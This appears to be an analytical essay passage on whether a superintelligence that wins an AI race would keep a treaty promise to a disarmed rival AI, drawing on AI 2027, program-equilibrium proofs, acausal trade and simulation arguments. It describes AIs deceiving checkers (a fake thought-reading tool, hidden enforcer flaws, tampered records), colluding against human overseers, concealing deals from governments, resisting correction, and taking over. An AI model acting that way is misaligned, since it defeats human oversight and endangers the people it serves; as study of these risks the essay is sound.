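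Yudkowsky and Soares would tell the committee to keep its promise to DeepCent-2. Although they don't expect superintelligences to keep promises to humans, they think humans should never make a deal with an AI and then be the first to break it, whether or not the AI is conscious. Before disarming, DeepCent-2 could insist on a change to the Spec that requires Safer-4 to refuse any order to break the promise. The committee could later reverse the change, unless Safer-4 resisted that too. But OpenBrain's safety plan depends on being able to correct its AIs, and an AI that resists correction to keep a promise might also resist correction when it has made a mistake.

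## Proofs and mechanisms: agents that can inspect or bind each other

DeepCent-2 would have less reason to worry about Safer-4's character if it could read Safer-4's code and prove that Safer-4 would keep its promise, and no reason if the two AIs could build a mechanism that forced Safer-4 to keep it. Logicians and computer scientists have studied such proofs in simple games, and the AIs in *AI 2027* rely on such a mechanism.

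### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma each write a program to play for them. Each program reads the other's code, then cooperates or defects. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other CliqueBot would detect the difference and defect too. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to end the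 cooperation, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 come from rival companies, so their code would never match.

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulation contains a further simulation, and neither program ever finishes.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no other program can exploit it.

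The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. It applies to formal systems that can express statements about what they themselves can prove, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. According to Löb's theorem, if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P.

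Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the first will. In the same way, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
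4. The system can prove step 3 just from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that step 1 is hypothetical. If a proof of cooperation existed, the program's condition would be met, so the program would cooperate. Nobody needs to have such a proof at this step.

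Löb found the proof by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining this with L it can prove that both programs cooperate. By step 3, they do cooperate. So if L is provable, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

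The result depends on what each program tries to prove. If each one cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, both would defect, even though this rule sounds more trusting. The proof uses the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even when they use different axioms.

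### A program that exploits blind trust

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit programs like CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

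PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger proof system for the second test, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable in it, including the statement that DefectBot cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues argue that it isn't wrong to exploit CooperateBot, which cooperates no matter what its opponent does. They give a deliberately silly example in which somebody with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated and made them much sicker, but it was never going to, and nobody thinks they should repay the virus by spreading it.

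If Safer-4 reasoned like PrudentBot, it would take everything from a rival that was going to disarm no matter what Safer-4 did. An updateless Safer-4 would do the same. DeepCent-2 should therefore not want to look like CooperateBot.

No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that program in particular. This is true of PrudentBot too, so a superintelligence would not necessarily reason like PrudentBot just because it was intelligent.

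### From unlimited proofs to real inspection

In the original theory, FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and finds that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

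Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that can't read each other's code and have only partial information about which program they are facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. It also led to more cooperation in simulations that let successful programs spread. They see this partly as a danger, because AIs that people have asked to check one another might cooperate against those people instead.

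Other researchers have replaced proof with simulation. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, credits the most robust version to Caspar Oesterheld. His program occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent and copies its move. The blind cooperation stops the simulations from continuing forever. If it happens 5% of the time, two such programs run a chain of about twenty simulations on average.

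Glass thinks it is "hopeless in practice" to prove things about a program that an adversary wrote. In a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have since become fairly good at this kind of reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. But those programs are far simpler than Safer-4.

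Glass's own game uses strategies written in plain English, with a language model as referee. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Of the nine strategies in the first tournament, the one that always kept everything came last, because other dictators read it and gave it almost nothing. The sum was 60 units, and extra units were worth less to a player who already had many, so receiving one share made up for giving away about five. But every strategy in this game plays both roles. Once Safer-4 has won, it is always the dictator, so it has the same reason to share only if it might someday depend on someone else's generosity.

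### What the proofs leave out

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet." They point out that exchanging code with perfect reliability is artificial, and that even the limited proof searches might take impossibly long.

The results also assume that the program a player reads is the one that will act, and that players can't change their programs after submitting them. Submitting a program therefore binds the player, but DeepCent-2 can't be sure that Safer-4 has bound itself. If DeepCent-2 read Safer-4's code in July 2028, it would learn what that code does, but Safer-4 may have rewritten it many times by 2040.

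FairBots also act simultaneously, as soon as they have read each other's code, whereas DeepCent-2 disarms first and Safer-4 keeps its promise years later. This makes the logic easier in one respect. Safer-4 could follow the rule "if DeepCent-2 disarms, hand over 20 units." DeepCent-2 wouldn't need Löb's theorem to understand this rule, because the rule depends on what DeepCent-2 does, not on a proof of what it will do. But DeepCent-2 would have to show that Safer-4 will still follow the rule in 2040, after everything it has learned and changed about itself by then.

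In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticize people who hope to make AI safe by running it through a theorem prover. Nobody knows of a theorem that we could prove about an AI acting in an unknown environment and that would guarantee good behavior in the ordinary sense. A theorem about a single promise might be easier to state, but it would still have to define terms like "a fifth of space" and "hand over" precisely enough that Safer-4 couldn't find a loophole.

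The proofs also don't settle the terms of an agreement. Barasz and colleagues leave open how agents that can read each other's code would divide a prize. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 might each be able to prove that the other would keep any bargain it made, and still go to war over whether to split the prize 80 to 20 or 83 to 17.

### Building an enforcer piece by piece

If the AIs build an enforcer, DeepCent-2 doesn't have to prove anything about Safer-4's future decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third and gradually give it power until it was strong enough to carry out the deal. They compare this to two rulers who seal an alliance by marrying and having a child, except that the AIs could design the child and understand it in detail.

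*AI 2027* argues that anyone who knows how to make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make one follow a treaty. This may put DeepCent-2 at a disadvantage, because OpenBrain learned how to align its AIs and DeepCent didn't. DeepCent-2 may therefore have to learn the method from the AI it is trying to check.

The new AI, Consensus-1, gains power as both countries replace their chips with ones built for the treaty. In *AI 2027*'s example, a side that defects when 30% of the chips are new has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other side has.

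Suppose Safer-4 starts with 80 of every 100 chips, each side's chance of winning a war equals the share of all chips it still controls, and the new chips fight whoever defects. The war still destroys 20 units. The table shows what each AI could expect if it defected partway through.

| Chips replaced on both sides | Safer-4 defects | DeepCent-2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 |
| 30% | 44.8 | 11.2 |
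| 50% | 32 | 8 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Even at the start, neither AI gains by defecting, and each new chip makes defecting less attractive. Either side could hide a few datacenters, but its own treaty chips would help track them down.

All this assumes that Consensus-1 is loyal to the treaty. If it secretly works for Safer-4, every chip that China replaces makes Safer-4 stronger. If DeepCent-2 discovers this after half of China's chips have been replaced, it controls only 10 of every 100 chips and can expect 8 units from war, down from 16 at the start. Replacing the chips in stages protects DeepCent-2 against open defection, but not against a corrupt enforcer. DeepCent-2 should therefore do most of its checking before China replaces any chips.

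The bargain also has to survive until there are enough new chips. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, making them takes nearly a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between most of the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total, and the United States watches for secret biological weapons. The economy suffers badly. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attempt a takeover if the treaty fails.

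### Enforcing a treaty or merging goals

Consensus-1 serves a different purpose in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's AI is Agent-5, which is misaligned like DeepCent-2. The two AIs tell their governments that a shared successor will look after both countries, but Consensus-1 actually replaces both AIs and inherits their goals. Writers on AI sometimes call this kind of agreement a value handshake.

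| | Slowdown ending | Race ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Purpose of Consensus-1 | Enforce the treaty | Pursue both AIs' goals | Enforce the treaty |
| The original AIs | Safer-4's line keeps improving | Consensus-1 replaces both | All three wait for their shares |

A merger helps the weaker AI because the stronger AI no longer exists as a separate agent that could break the bargain. Its successor wants to give the weaker AI's goals their share.

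But the merger is easy to get wrong. If Consensus-1 simply valued Safer-4's units at 0.8 each and DeepCent-2's at 0.2, it would give all 100 units to Safer-4's goals. For the same reason, a Safer-4 that cared a little about DeepCent-2's units would still take everything. The AIs could avoid this by writing the split directly into Consensus-1's goals, but then Consensus-1 would be enforcing a treaty again.

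Gatlen doubts that AIs could merge their goals. An AI's values are mixed up with the rest of its network, and nobody knows how to extract them and put them into another system. Gatlen sees about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with 99% accuracy, and thinks the two AIs might prefer to fight. Gatlen says these figures are guesses. The objection is also weaker against the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 only has to know which stars belong to DeepCent-2 and keep Safer-4 away from them, without sharing DeepCent-2's goals.

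The 2026 scenario also includes a looser kind of merger, which the AI Futures Project compares to a merger of two companies. After Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 and Deep-1 (which later becomes Deep-2) work together throughout DeepCent's systems. Within weeks, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4. By then Deep-2 has learned most of what Agent-4 could teach it and is nearly as capable. Deep-2 stays loyal anyway, but it still needs allies against a stronger United States, so its loyalty is little evidence of how it would behave if it had won.

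### Whether a weaker AI can check a stronger one

Gatlen's main objection, that the stronger AI may be deceiving the weaker one, is a version of the "lemon problem" in economics, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the salesman wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if they are at least 80% sure that the car works. DeepCent-2 likewise has to be at least 80% sure of getting its 20 units.

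Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to keep their word only to those who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers, much as some car salesmen are honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else. They don't think humans can tell the two apart.

DeepCent-2 is much closer to having the ability than humans are. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200 in February 2028, and DeepCent-1 by a factor of 150. Their successors may not be very far apart either. But in the race ending, DeepCent-2 is only "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, while Agent-5 goes through the equivalent of a century of development in six months. The objection is strongest in the race ending, which is the one Gatlen was writing about.

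What DeepCent-2 can inspect may matter as much as its intelligence. Even Safer-4 needed DeepCent-2's weights to prove that DeepCent-2 was misaligned. The United States would probably be unwilling to give Safer-4's weights to a hostile AI, which could use them to improve itself.

The AI Futures Project's scenario shows what fuller access might achieve. The American government gives Elara-3 and Agent-4 each other's memories and records, and they spend a week running hundreds of tests. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, although Agent-4 is more capable and has tampered with its records. But human scientists find the results ambiguous. The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its author finds plausible.

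DeepCent-2 also doesn't have to understand all of Safer-4, as long as it understands Consensus-1. DeepCent-2 is helping to design Consensus-1 and can reject any part it can't follow. Safer-4 could also give DeepCent-2 proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A simple program like Lean's proof checker can verify the work of a far more intelligent mathematician. But checking the proof doesn't show whether the theorem describes the real chips or leaves Safer-4 some other way to cheat.

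DeepCent-2 should also be careful about using Safer-4's tools. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AIs' thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

DeepCent-2's checks don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose Safer-4 could hide a flaw in Consensus-1 that would let Safer-4 take everything later. If DeepCent-2 misses the flaw, Safer-4 gets 100 units. If DeepCent-2 finds it, they go to war and Safer-4 can expect 64. Safer-4 gets 80 units by building Consensus-1 honestly, so honesty is better if DeepCent-2 would find the flaw more than about 56% of the time.

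But Safer-4 must also believe that DeepCent-2 would go to war over a flaw. Once DeepCent-2 has found one, it would do better to have Safer-4 fix the flaw and accept 20 units than to fight for 16. If Safer-4 expects this, it loses nothing by being caught and can keep trying until DeepCent-2 misses a flaw. To prevent this, DeepCent-2 would have to commit itself to war over any flaw it finds, and then it might start a war over an honest mistake.

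Gatlen adds that this checking takes time, during which humans may become suspicious or somebody may develop a stronger AI. In the slowdown ending, factories begin switching to the new chips only a month after the deal. That is very fast for humans, but Safer-4's researchers think at 40 times human speed, so a month is more than three years of work for them. The AIs also have to hide the real deal only from China and the public.

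### A lottery over which AI survives

Because of these difficulties, Gatlen suggests the AIs might prefer a weighted lottery. Suppose a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to a random draw with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2 and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5, which would double each AI's chance of taking control. The AIs wouldn't have to merge their goals, and the winner would never have to share anything.

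In the running example, a lottery that gave Safer-4 an 80% chance of all 100 units would be worth the same on average as the 80 to 20 split, and it would leave Safer-4 no promise to keep in 2040. DeepCent-2 might like this if it cared only about its average share. Safer-4 probably wouldn't, because humanity would have a 20% chance of losing everything.

Gatlen admits that the lottery has its own commitment problem. The loser has to let itself be deleted, and it would rather fight. After losing the draw, DeepCent-2 could expect 16 units from war and Safer-4 could expect 64, while either would get nothing from honoring the result, so the stronger AI would have more reason to cheat. An AI could also hide a copy of itself before the draw. Somebody would have to make sure that the loser was gone, and if the AIs could build an enforcer they both trusted to do that, they could use it to enforce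 the split instead.

### If Safer-4 outgrows the enforcer

As long as Consensus-1 works, anyone who wanted to break the bargain would have to overcome most of the world's chips. DeepCent-2 can therefore ignore most questions about the character and reasoning of Safer-4, its successors and the Oversight Committee.

But Consensus-1 has to remain strong enough for as long as the bargain lasts. If the robot economy doubled the world's computing power every year, the chips that existed in 2028 would provide only about 1/4,000 of it by 2040. Consensus-1 would therefore have to control the factories that make new chips, including any in space.

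Consensus-1 might also fall behind in intelligence. *AI 2027* first describes the new chips as able to run only Consensus-1, and later as able to run only AIs that comply with the treaty. The second description fits the rest of the story better, since Safer-4's line keeps improving and becomes Safer-∞ by 2029. If so, Consensus-1 has to judge whether an AI that may be far more intelligent than itself is still complying. DeepCent-2 had the same problem in 2028, but Consensus-1 may face a much wider gap in intelligence.

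The treaty could limit how fast Safer-4 improves. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments replace their ban on AI progress with a "speed limit" once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's chips. A limit makes an enforcer's job easier, but it slows down medicine, science and everything else people want from AI, which would give them a reason to relax it. Alternatively, Consensus-1 could improve as quickly as Safer-4. It would then have to ensure that each new version of itself kept the goal of upholding the treaty. It would also be the most powerful agent in the world, and DeepCent-2 would depend on Consensus-1's goals, which it at least helped to choose, instead of Safer-4's.

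DeepCent-2 could also ask to receive its share sooner. If it received ships and a few nearby stars while Consensus-1 was still strong, it would have something even if Consensus-1 later failed. But it could use those resources to build weapons, and Safer-4 would want Consensus-1 to watch for that too.

If Safer-4 outgrows Consensus-1, it becomes a Winner, and whether it keeps the promise depends on its character again. DeepCent-2 could prepare for this by asking for a second safeguard in 2028, such as a change to Safer-4's goals that makes it dislike breaking this promise. Safer-4 would lose almost nothing by agreeing while Consensus-1 worked, because it would have to keep the promise anyway. If it refused, DeepCent-2 would have reason to suspect that Safer-4 expected Consensus-1 to fail. Even if it agreed, DeepCent-2 would need to look inside Safer-4 to check that the change was real.

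## Acausal arguments: rival winners elsewhere and the risk of being tested

Suppose Consensus-1 has failed, Safer-4 does not value promises, and Safer-4 has found proof that DeepCent-2 would have signed the deal anyway. Some writers on AI think Safer-4 could still benefit from handing over the 20 units, because of agents it will never meet. A victorious DeepCent-2 in another possible world might repay it. Safer-4's choice might be evidence of what similar AIs do in distant parts of the universe. Or Safer-4's victory might be a simulation that someone is running to see how it behaves.

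Much of this writing concerns acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other but can reason about what the other would do. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the idea in a half-joking April Fools' Day essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Two people in separate rooms play the prisoner's dilemma. They can't talk, but each has a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. Each can propose a deal to the simulated player and see whether it accepts and sticks to it. If both simulations do, both people cooperate.

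### What a victorious DeepCent-2 would have done

Alexander's essay also describes a problem called counterfactual mugging. God tells a man that He flipped a coin and it came up heads, and asks him for $5. If the coin had come up tails, God would have given the man $1,000,000, but only if He predicted that the man would pay on heads. God's predictions are always right. Most people aren't tempted to pay, since the million is no longer available. But anyone designing an AI before the toss would want it to pay, because an AI that pays gets $499,997.50 on average and one that refuses gets nothing.

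The man has less reason to pay than Parfit's hitchhiker, whose driver rescued him. The man knows he will never receive the benefit he would be paying for, so someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay out of gratitude can't give the same reason for the man to pay. An updateless agent pays in both cases, because it follows the policy that looked best before the coin fell.

Alexander turns the problem into an argument for charity. A poor man tells a rich man that, before God decided which of them would be rich, he had resolved to be generous if he won, provided the other man would have done the same. Alexander admits that this ignores two difficulties. The poor man may be unable to predict the rich man's thoughts, and may have made his resolution only after learning he was poor.

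The two AIs are better placed on both counts, because each can study the other before signing and neither knows for certain in 2028 which of them will end up able to break the bargain. Suppose Safer-4 has an 80% chance of becoming the Winner and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, perhaps because a hidden flaw in Consensus-1 might favor either side. There has been no war, so the Winner controls all 100 units. DeepCent-2 resolves that if it wins, it will give Safer-4 the agreed 80 units, as long as Safer-4 would also have kept to the split had it won. This gives an updateless Safer-4 a reason to give DeepCent-2 its 20 units. The reason doesn't depend on why DeepCent-2 signed, so it could still hold even given proof that the promise made no difference in 2028.

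Whether Safer-4 gains from such a trade depends on how much it values extra units when it already has many. The table compares a world where the Winner takes everything with one where the Winner keeps to the 80 to 20 split, whichever AI wins. The figures are averages over who wins.

| How value grows with resources | Safer-4, Winner takes all | Safer-4, split kept | DeepCent-2, Winner takes all | DeepCent-2, split kept |
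|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| As the square root | 8 | 8.9 | 2 | 4.5 |

If value is proportional to resources, an 80% chance of all 100 units is worth as much as a certain 80 units, and neither side gains from the trade. If value grows as the square root of resources, the trade works like insurance. Safer-4 gives up a little when it wins (the value it gets falls from 10 to 8.9) and avoids getting nothing when it loses.

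Both AIs can gain from a deal even if only one of them values insurance. Suppose Safer-4's value grows as the square root of the resources it gets, and DeepCent-2's grows in proportion to its resources. They could agree that Safer-4 gets 78 units and DeepCent-2 gets 22, whoever wins. Safer-4's average value rises from 8 to 8.8, and DeepCent-2 gets 22 units instead of an average of 20.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a one-sided trade like this between worlds where humans build an aligned superintelligence and worlds where a misaligned AI takes over. Humans would give such an AI ten planets in the worlds they win. In return, the AI would leave the people on Earth alone in the worlds it wins, giving up one planet. An AI that values every planet equally should accept if humans had more than about a 9% chance of winning. Humans should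 accept if they care more about saving their families in the worlds they lose than about filling ten more planets in the worlds they win. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind where it is.

Safer-4 may be more like the total utilitarian than the worried parent. It hopes to fill the universe with thriving colonies, and it may think the last thousand are worth as much as the first. DeepCent-2 wants to accumulate hardware and information forever, which suggests that it also values each addition as much as the last. If so, neither AI would value insurance, and this argument gives Safer-4 no reason to keep its promise.

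### Whether the other winner would pay, and whether it exists

Even a Safer-4 that wanted insurance would have to believe that DeepCent-2 would have kept its side of the bargain if it had won. With square-root values, Safer-4 would need to be at least 47% sure of this for keeping the promise to be better than taking everything. It is well placed to find out, because it can examine DeepCent-2 at length after defeating it. If it finds that DeepCent-2 would have kept all 100 units, it has no trading partner. DeepCent-2 therefore has good reason to become an AI that keeps this kind of bargain, even though it will probably lose.

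DeepCent-2's share also depends on how much Safer-4 should imagine not knowing. Alexander suggests that superintelligences might give weaker ones more weight than their power warrants, to do better in the cases where they turn out to be the weaker party. If Safer-4 imagined that it was equally likely to have been either AI, and had square-root values, it would prefer an even split to an 80–20 one. If it imagined a moment in 2028 when it already had an 80% chance of winning, it would see no need to give DeepCent-2 so much. If it now believes that its victory was certain all along, it might give nothing. DeepCent-2 could therefore receive anything from 0 to 50 units, and there is no settled way to choose the starting point.

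Some people object to making sacrifices for the sake of worlds that don't exist. One commenter on Matolcsi's post says he cares only about the real world and won't pretend otherwise. Wei Dai replies that it would then be puzzling for him to want to bind his later self, who will know more about which world is real. The commenter answers that the two selves have different incentives, since only the earlier one can still influence the prediction. Dai adds that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he knows of nothing better.

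The objection no longer holds if the other worlds are real. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If DeepCent-2 had a 20% chance of winning, one might suppose that it won in a fifth of the branches, where an actual DeepCent-2 is deciding whether to keep its promise.

Nate Soares thinks this confuses two kinds of probability. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving AI is describing their own uncertainty, and the outcome may already be almost the same in every branch. If the losing side had needed 75 quantum coin tosses to go its way, it would win in about one branch in 38 sextillion. Soares calculates that the winners in those branches could hardly secure a single star for the losers in the others, even if they traded away everything they had. Likewise, OpenBrain's lead in computing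 power may have settled DeepCent-2's defeat years before, even though neither AI could be sure of it.

Matolcsi replies that the branches could have separated earlier. Over decades, small quantum differences change who is born, and Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses make a great deal of difference over fifty years. But Soares points out that the winners in branches that separated earlier have less in common with the people they would be saving, and many more lost populations to consider. The problem is worse for the two AIs, because a world that branched off in 1980 would probably contain neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent. The AI that won there would never have made a bargain with anything like Safer-4.

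### Keeping a promise as evidence about other Winners

Safer-4 might not need a particular trading partner if its own choice were evidence about Winners in general. Oesterheld develops this idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. But they get $38 each if they all cooperate and only $5 each if they all defect.

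If the players think alike, a player who decides to cooperate has reason to expect that others have decided the same. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points, because 13% of $38 is about $5. With a thousand players, a quarter of a percentage point is enough.

Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth often think alike closely enough for this to matter. But the universe may be so large that it contains vast numbers of agents who reason about such problems as we do, and then even weak correlations between their choices and ours add up. In one of his examples, 99.99% of agents reason nothing like us about these problems, but a billion others do reason like us, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more agents to cooperate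 if we do. They would promote what we value in places we can't reach, and we would do the same for them.

This could change what an evidential Safer-4 does after its victory. Safer-4 learns nothing new about DeepCent-2 by keeping its promise, since it knows DeepCent-2 has disarmed, but keeping it may be evidence that Winners it can't observe keep theirs too. This works only while Safer-4 doesn't know what they do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who handles the replies to Hofstadter's game and tells each player, with near certainty, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player who believes this learns almost nothing more about the others from their own choice, so they defect, as does nearly everyone else who gets such a message. Safer-4 would be in the same position if it became able to simulate the other Winners accurately, unless it was updateless and had adopted its policy before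 simulating them.

News that other Winners keep their promises may also be worth less to Safer-4 than it first appears. Suppose similar pairs of AIs struck the 80 to 20 bargain in a hundred worlds, and AIs with Safer-4's values became the Winner in 80 of them. If every Winner takes everything, these AIs get 100 units in each of the 80 worlds they won, or 8,000 in total. If every Winner keeps its promise, they get 80 units in each of the hundred worlds, which is also 8,000. So if Safer-4 values every unit equally, it has no reason to hope that Winners keep their promises.

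With square-root values the total rises from 800 to about 894, but only if the square root applies to each world separately. It would for an AI that wants some flourishing everywhere. If Safer-4 cares about the total flourishing in the universe, a difference of 20 units is tiny by comparison, so it will again treat every unit as equally valuable.

Safer-4 might even find that keeping its promise is evidence of a worse outcome. It probably reasons most like other aligned AIs trained in the same way, and those AIs share its values. If its choice is evidence only about them, keeping the promise suggests that aligned AIs give up 20 units in each of 80 worlds and get nothing in return. Oesterheld accepts that agents have little need to trade with near-copies that want the same things. But he doubts that an agent's choice is evidence only about near-copies, because agents with completely different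 goals can use the same decision theory.

Oesterheld argues that someone who acts for a particular reason learns nothing from doing so about people who don't accept that reason. If Safer-4 keeps its promise because of an argument about correlated choices, it learns nothing about Winners who have rejected the argument or never thought of it. Nor can it escape the argument by making an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who decides it is rational to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to adopt this policy, but they have the same motive to make exceptions for themselves.

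Oesterheld finds larger gains where agents can help each other while giving up little. In his example, someone who cares only about suffering has already removed most of it from their own world. They can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or build a happy and interesting society that is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about other things. Safer-4 might have similar opportunities if some of the resources it promised are worth much more to an AI like DeepCent-2 than to itself. That would be a reason to give DeepCent-2 those resources, whether or not Safer-4 had promised them.

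The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. Its *Overview* lists follow-up work as recent as 2025 but notes that the subject is not a current research priority for the center.

### Whether breaking a promise cuts a civilization off

A footnote to Redwood Research's post on deals with misaligned AIs gives a possible reason for humans to keep their word to an AI that can no longer hurt them. Breaking their word would "decorrelate" humanity from civilizations that keep their promises, which would make those civilizations less inclined to cooperate with us. If this is right, a Winner that cheats DeepCent-2 would lose DeepCent-2's goodwill and also make trustworthy civilizations less inclined to cooperate with it.

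A reader of Redwood Research's post questions whether anyone can keep their choices from correlating with those of similar civilizations. If humans break a promise to an early AI, they learn that civilizations like theirs tend to break such promises. This is bad news only if AIs elsewhere would have been more willing to make deals with honest civilizations, and the reader isn't sure they would. In the running example, it would be bad news if weaker AIs in other worlds could tell that Winners cheat and went to war as a result, since each war destroys 20 units. But those AIs could tell only if they were good at predicting the Winners in their own worlds.

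Oesterheld's paper supports the reader on the main point. He considers agents who try to profit by changing how they are correlated with others. An agent whose choices were never correlated with anyone's gains nothing from such a change, because it can simply defect. An agent whose choices are correlated must expect similar agents to make the same change, and then everyone defects more. On this view, a Safer-4 that breaks its promise learns that there are fewer honest civilizations than it had hoped, rather than losing its place among them.

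The reader also sees a more general reason for humans to treat early AIs well, which is that agents with other values may be in charge elsewhere, and the early AIs there may share human values. But this is a reason to be generous to early AIs however they behave. DeepCent-2 would have the same claim on Safer-4 if it had never disarmed, and the size of its claim would not depend on the 20 units in the contract. The contract might still help, because "Keep any bargain that the other side has kept" is a simple rule that very different AIs could arrive at separately, whereas each would have its own idea of a generous share.

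Redwood Research doubts that early AIs could cooperate in this way with advanced alien civilizations, because their situations are too different. A Winner's situation is much more similar to that of those civilizations, but it would still have to accept philosophical assumptions that Redwood calls controversial.

### Whether the victory is real

Near the end of his essay, Alexander wonders whether some superintelligence is simulating minds with various values to find out which would make good bargaining partners. Safer-4's victory would make a good test, since it involves a helpless rival, an old promise and no visible penalty for breaking it. Safer-4 wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to take this possibility seriously, because even a causal reasoner will keep its promise if it thinks that reneging might cause a tester to punish it.

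Suppose a tester would take everything from an AI that breaks its promise and leave all 80 units to an AI that keeps it. The calculation is then the same as for an alien civilization that would take everything from a promise-breaker. Safer-4 does better to keep its promise if the probability of a test is higher than the promised share, which is 20% here and would be 1% for a promise of one unit.

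A tester that offers a smaller reward has less influence on the winning AI. Let p be the probability that the victory is a test, s the share promised to the rival, and R what the tester gives an AI that keeps its promise. If the tester gives a promise-breaker nothing, keeping the promise is better when p/(1 − p) is greater than s/R.

| Promised share (units) | Tester's reward (units) | Probability of a test needed |
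|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |

Matolcsi proposes a way to make such tests likely. If humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe, they should use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. A misaligned AI that takes over one of these societies receives ten real planets if it leaves people alive and free on Earth and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on. There would be many more simulated takeovers than real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should suspect that its own takeover is simulated.

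### Soares's objection and the replies

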